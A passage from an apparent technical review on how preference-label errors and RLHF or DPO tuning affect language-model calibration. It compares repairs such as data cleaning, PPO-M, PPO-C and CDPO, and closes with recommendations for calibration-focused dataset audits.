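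Tuning can also make a model worse at recognising its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to verify its answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and only 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the training data. The chosen responses in that data were marked as correct, so wrong labels are an unlikely cause. One explanation suggested in the paper is that the model learned to treat its answers as correct in general. But the percentages cover only errors, so they don't show whether the tuned model also raised fewer false alarms.

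### When the reward model scores stated confidence

None of these comparisons varies only the reward model. Leng and colleagues come closer, because they included a stated confidence in some of the responses that the reward model scored. The reward models they examined gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, even among rejected responses. Leng and colleagues then tested whether PPO would pass this bias on to the tuned model.

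The researchers used PPO to train a version of Llama3-8B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, using 20,480 prompts. In one run, the prompts were ordinary requests. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and the same uncorrected reward model scored the whole response, including the confidence rating. The researchers then tested the starting model and both PPO-trained models on six benchmarks, asking for a direct answer and a confidence rating.

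Each of the last three columns below shows the sum of accuracy and ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, this sum is its average stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the average is lower than the sum.

| Benchmark | ECE at start | ECE after ordinary PPO | ECE after PPO with confidence prompts | Implied confidence at start | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence prompts |
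|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

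Ordinary PPO mostly improved this model's calibration, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. ECE fell on four of the six benchmarks, and on nine of twelve tests when those with step-by-step reasoning are included. On CommonsenseQA, stated confidence seems to have risen by about one point while accuracy rose by nearly five, so the model became better calibrated without lowering its stated confidence. Their summary fits Mistral-7B better. Ordinary PPO raised that model's ECE on five of six benchmarks with direct answers, but by no more than 0.017.

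PPO with confidence prompts is the better test because only there could the reward model's preference for high numbers directly affect training. It raised Llama's ECE above the starting value in nine of the twelve tests. The implied confidence is close to 1 on every benchmark, which suggests that Llama learned to answer "10" to almost everything. Its stated confidence also stopped being useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.59 to 0.51. ECE alone can be badly misleading. On object counting, it fell slightly even though stated confidence apparently reached its maximum.

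The amplification formula predicts this crowding at the top of the scale even if the reward model scores "10" only slightly higher than "7".

The run with confidence prompts also had less varied prompts than ordinary PPO, because many of them contained the same instruction. Leng and colleagues think this explains the run's slightly lower scores for general conversation. The repetition is unlikely to explain the overconfidence, because another run used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, and its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.121 instead of 0.222.

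## Repairing the data, the reward or the model

Developers can correct a preference dataset before training, change the reward during training, or train the tuned model further afterwards. The experiments on data cleaning measured the quality of the resulting answers but not calibration, so what is known about calibration comes from the other two methods.

### Deleting or flipping suspect pairs

After an audit, a developer can delete the suspect pairs or swap their chosen and rejected responses. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored each trained model's answers.

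The table shows average scores for three ways of flagging a pair: when GPT-4o, most of six public reward models, or all six score the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
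| most of six, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| most of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| all six, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| all six, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Deletion scored higher than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, including those with two further ways of flagging pairs. One reason is that an auditor's mistakes do more harm when they lead to a flip, because flipping a correct label removes a vote for the better response, as deletion does, and also adds one for the worse response. In the HH-RLHF audit by Song and colleagues, Gemini judged only about a third of the flagged pairs to be faulty, so flipping all of them would have made many correct labels wrong.

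Flipping the label also can't help when both responses are bad. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the six models had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a request for product descriptions without any product data.

Cleaning often did harm. Only 22 of the 52 cleaned datasets produced a higher average score than the original data. Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the new model's answer at least as good as the old one's. Most of these rates exceed 50%, but they include ties, so two identical models that tied on a fifth of prompts would each reach 60%. When they flipped the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that most of the six models had flagged, the rate was 55% even though the average score had halved.

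Deleting the pairs that most of the six models rejected was the most dependable method. It raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset, even with a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels. Across five base models, it raised the average score in 15 of 20 combinations. It is unclear why deleting only the pairs that all six models rejected halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, since the majority rule deletes those same pairs and more. If each result comes from a single training run, chance may explain some of these differences.

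These scores could also fail to show a loss of calibration. One of the six voting models is ArmoRM, which Leng and colleagues found to favor high stated confidence even in rejected responses. If the other voting models have the same bias, they will tend to flag pairs in which a cautious answer rightly won. The reward model that scores the finished models may also have this bias, and would then score an overconfident model higher.

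### Retraining on the audited HH-RLHF

Song and colleagues tested their audit by training Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of HH-RLHF. They measured how often the implicit reward agreed with the test labels, before and after correcting the test errors that Gemini confirmed. The column of flipped test pairs covers the 142 pairs whose labels they reversed.

| Training data | Pairs | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Flipped test pairs | Loss on corrected labels |
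|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% | 0.567 |
| confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% | 0.566 |
| all flagged pairs deleted | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% | 0.567 |
| confirmed inversions flipped, other errors deleted | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% | 0.563 |

The best overall gain is 0.5–0.6 percentage points, but it is not robust. A second run of the version with flipped labels reached only 68.55% on the original test labels, 0.1 points higher than training on the uncleaned data, though the two runs used different builds of the training program. The gain of 3.5 points on the flipped test pairs is a difference of only five pairs.

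A better-controlled test continued training from a shared checkpoint, with five random seeds for the uncleaned data and five for the repaired data. The repaired data raised accuracy by only 0.15 points on the whole corrected test set, but by 3.6 points on the flipped pairs, where every run on repaired data beat every run on uncleaned data. The effect on those pairs is probably real. But Gemini chose the corrections in both the training and the test data, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Deleting flagged pairs without consulting Gemini raised accuracy as much, which suggests that Gemini's preferences do not explain the whole gain.

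Song and colleagues report no ECE. Their closest measure is the DPO loss, which improves when a model ranks more pairs correctly or when its probabilities fit the labels better. The loss alone doesn't distinguish between the two. In the runs with five seeds, the repaired data also widened the average reward gap by 0.038. Binning the predictions by confidence would show whether the wider gap was justified.

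Even a large calibration benefit would be hard to detect here, because flips and deletions affected only 2.4% of the training pairs. Judging by Gemini's verdicts on random pairs, most of the wrong labels probably remained.

### How cleaning can overshoot

The flip formula shows what more thorough cleaning could do to a reward model's probabilities. Suppose again that 90% of people prefer response A and that 20% of labels flip at random. Of 100 labels, 74 then favour A and 26 favour B. Of those 26, 18 are errors and 8 come from people who really do prefer B. An audit that looks for labels out of line with similar pairs can't tell the two groups apart, so assume that it flags the same share of each:

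| Share of labels for B that the audit flags | Probability of A after deletion | Probability of A after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cleaning first corrects the underconfidence that random errors cause, but continued cleaning makes the model overconfident. A developer who tested the model on labels cleaned the same way would miss this change. To know when to stop, the developer needs several independent labels per pair for at least a sample of the pairs. Yeh and Li also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

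### Training a reward model on stated confidence

Cleaning can't add a comparison that the dataset never contained. Preference pairs rarely include confidence scores, so Leng and colleagues created such comparisons from existing pairs. They made two copies of each response, one with a high score and one with a low score, and trained existing reward models further on this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

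The first term favours high confidence on the chosen response, and the second favours low confidence on the rejected one. The method, called PPO-M, then runs PPO with the corrected reward model.

Suppose labellers choose a certain kind of response in a share c of its pairs. The loss is lowest when the bonus for stating high rather than low confidence is

ln(c / (1 − c))

The bonus is +1.39 for responses that labellers choose 80% of the time and −0.85 for those they choose 30% of the time. If the reward model can't distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, c is 0.5 and the bonus is zero, because every pair contains one of each. The loss therefore removes a general preference for high numbers even if many labels are wrong.

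### Adjusting the reward during PPO

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from the response before the reward model sees it, and then adjusts the reward:

new reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. After each batch, the running average moves a tenth of the way to the batch's mean score. If the average is 1.0 and the next batch's mean is 2.0, it becomes 1.1. A response that scores 2.1 is then 1.0 above average. Its reward is 2.9 if the stated confidence is 9 out of 10, and 1.7 if it is 3. For a response that scores 0.1, the reward is −0.7 with a confidence of 9 and 0.5 with a confidence of 3. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for better-than-average responses and lowers it for worse ones.

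The average has to be updated during training because scores usually rise during PPO. If it were fixed, more and more responses would score above it, so high confidence would nearly always be rewarded. When Leng and colleagues used a fixed reference, the ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, compared with 0.046 with the running average.

These are the results for Llama3-8B with direct answers. The baseline is PPO with the same confidence prompts and the uncorrected reward model:

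| Benchmark | ECE, baseline | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, PPO-M | Accuracy, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 10.5% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| SciQ | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 77.5% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 44.1% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| Object counting | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
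| Professional knowledge | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 50.1% | 50.2% | 48.0% |

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered the ECE on every benchmark with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement seems to come from lower stated confidence overall, because stated confidence became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one averaged 0.51 for the baseline, 0.56 for PPO-M and 0.54 for PPO-C, compared with 0.55 before any PPO. On TruthfulQA, it was only 0.49 with PPO-C, despite the large drop in ECE.

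Models can remain very overconfident after PPO-C. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the model was right about one time in ten when it had to answer without showing its work, but its average stated confidence was about 0.9, calculated by adding its ECE to its accuracy.

PPO-M and PPO-C didn't improve every result. With step-by-step reasoning, PPO-M had an ECE of 0.433 on professional knowledge, slightly above the 0.431 of ordinary PPO without confidence prompts. Combining the two methods worked worse than either alone, with an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA. When Leng and colleagues raised the adjustment factor in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2, the score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench fell slightly, from 8.03 to 7.87.

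### The version for DPO

CDPO, or calibrated DPO, adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss. Leng and colleagues applied it to models already tuned with DPO. As a control, they gave the same models more ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The results for Mistral-7B with direct answers were:

| Benchmark | ECE, original DPO model | ECE, more ordinary DPO | ECE, CDPO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CDPO |
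|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.677 | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| SciQ | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.104 | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| Object counting | 0.515 | 0.434 | 0.396 | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.257 | 49.1% | 49.7% |

Further training with ordinary DPO, the control, also lowered the ECE on all six benchmarks, so the confidence terms account for only part of the improvement. They account for more of it in Llama3-8B. On CommonsenseQA, further training with ordinary DPO left that model's ECE at 0.30, while CDPO lowered it to 0.17.

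CDPO also raised the chance that Mistral's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, from 0.55 to 0.61 on average. On SciQ this chance rose from 0.58 to 0.72 even though the ECE got slightly worse, perhaps because Mistral's stated confidence was now too low on easy questions. The largest loss was on object counting with step-by-step reasoning, where Llama's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 56.7%.

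### When the chosen response is wrong

PPO-M and CDPO treat the chosen response as the one that deserves confidence. An inverted label therefore trains the reward model to favour high confidence in the worse response and low confidence in the better one. PPO-C has a similar weakness because it relies on scores from a reward model trained on such labels.

Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality scores. They note that in one mathematics dataset, a small difference often means that both responses reach the same answer. But they did not filter four of their 12 source datasets this way, including the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, from which they took 2,500 random pairs. If 14.9% of those labels were wrong, the share Gemini judged wrong in HH-RLHF as a whole, about 370 pairs pushed training in the wrong direction.

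Randomly flipped labels only weaken the repair. If 15% of labels are flipped, a response that labellers should choose 80% of the time is chosen only 71% of the time, and the bonus for high confidence falls from 1.39 to 0.90. Systematic errors reverse the repair. If labellers can't check the facts and choose a confident falsehood 80% of the time, the reward model learns a bonus of 1.39 for expressing high confidence in the falsehood and an equal penalty for expressing high confidence in the truth.

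Even perfect labels don't solve the problem, because both responses may be wrong. Imagine questions on which each response has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the other. A perfect labeller picks the right response if there is exactly one and tosses a coin otherwise. The chosen response is still wrong in 0.7², or 49%, of the pairs. The next table shows what an ideal reward model that recognises right answers would learn from such labels, for hard and for easy questions:

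| Chance that a response is right | Bonus for high confidence on a right answer | Bonus on a wrong answer | High confidence pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1.73 | −0.62 | 26% |
| 90% | +0.20 | −2.94 | 94% |

On the hard questions, the tuned model gains by stating high confidence in an answer that is probably wrong, and on the easy ones, by stating low confidence in an answer with a 93% chance of being right. This happens because a preference label records whether a response beat one alternative, which depends on how good the alternative was. This may help explain the remaining overconfidence on GSM8K, though no one has tested the explanation.

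### Training on known answers

Where an answer key exists, developers can reward a model for stating its actual chance of being right. The logarithmic scoring rule gives ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) bases its reward on this rule.

PPO-C works differently because its adjustment rises in a straight line with stated confidence. Take a model that is right 70% of the time, and suppose that right answers score 1 above the running average and wrong ones 1 below:

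| Stated confidence | Average logarithmic reward | Average PPO-C adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | −0.61 | +0.16 |
| 0.90 | −0.76 | +0.32 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 | +0.39 |

The logarithmic reward is highest at the true rate of 0.70. PPO-C always gives a higher reward for a more extreme number, so only the β penalty and the limited length of training limit how extreme the model's numbers become.

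The amplification described in the last section becomes useful with the logarithmic rule. At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.15 in expected reward between stating 0.7 and stating 0.9 multiplies the odds that the model states 0.7, the honest number, by almost five. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1 gets a reward of minus infinity, so developers have to cap the stated confidence slightly below 1.

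Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning as a remedy for their tuned models. This method also relies on known answers, as do the simpler temperature scaling they use as a baseline and the supervised fine-tuning that Xie and colleagues tested.

These methods rely on an answer key instead of labellers' taste, so errors in the key affect calibration. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time is marked correct only about 81% of the time and learns to state that level of confidence. Much of what people ask has no answer key, including the requests for advice and explanation that preference data were meant to cover, and good calibration on trivia doesn't guarantee good calibration on medical advice.

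### The repairs compared

| Repair | Defect it addresses | Labels it needs | Measured effect | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletion by majority of reward models (Yeh and Li) | inverted labels, poor prompts | none beyond those in the dataset | higher average score on four datasets; no calibration result | biases that the reward models share |
| flipping or deleting confirmed errors (Song and colleagues) | isolated inverted labels | verdicts from a language model | accuracy up 0.15–0.6 points; no calibration result | errors that similar pairs repeat |
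| removing the direction for doubt (Fein and colleagues) | penalty on hedges in the reward model | hedged and plain copies of answers | average accuracy lost to a hedge falls to near zero | weak preference for hedging wrong answers |
| PPO-M (Leng and colleagues) | preference for high stated confidence | existing preference labels | ECE on CommonsenseQA 0.222 → 0.121 | inverted labels, pairs with two wrong answers |
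| PPO-C (Leng and colleagues) | the same | none beyond the reward model | ECE on CommonsenseQA 0.222 → 0.046 | errors in the reward model, incentive for extreme numbers |
| CDPO (Leng and colleagues) | the same, in DPO | existing preference labels | ECE on CommonsenseQA 0.177 → 0.051 | same as PPO-M |
| temperature scaling (Xiao and colleagues) | general sharpening of answer probabilities | known answers | 42–60% of ECE removed | order of confidence, confidence stated in words |
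| supervised fine-tuning (Xie and colleagues) | poor calibration on the trained tasks | known answers | ECE 0.163 → 0.034 | tasks without an answer key |

The ECE values come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The two repairs that change the dataset have no calibration results, and the others leave its wrong labels in place. A developer could combine data cleaning with a repair to the reward or the model, but should test the combination, since PPO-M and PPO-C interfered with each other.

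### What an audit aimed at calibration should report

A single error rate doesn't show whether wrong labels make a model overconfident, underconfident or merely less accurate. An audit could answer that question with these measurements:

1. The error rate in a random sample of pairs, with several people judging each pair alone and checking its facts. To estimate a rate near 15% to within two percentage points, the auditor needs about 1,200 pairs.
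2. The direction of the errors. Among the wrong labels, the auditor should count how often the more confident response won, and do the same for longer responses.
3. The number of pairs in which only one response hedges, split by which response is correct. Pairs with equally correct responses show whether labellers penalise the hedge itself.
4. The split of votes on a sample with at least ten labels per pair, so that developers can distinguish dissent from error before they delete anything.
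5. What the cleaning removed, including the share of deleted pairs in which a hedged response or an "I don't know" had won.
6. The reward model's accuracy and ECE, with each pair in both orders, on the original and on the corrected test labels. The auditor should also state whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and report results separately for pairs that divide annotators.
7. The reward model's scores for right and wrong answers, each in a plain and a hedged version, and again with high and low stated confidence.
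8. The tuned model's accuracy, average confidence, ECE and ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, before and after the repair. Developers should use several seeds and the same β and prompts, and include a control that gets the same extra training without the repair.
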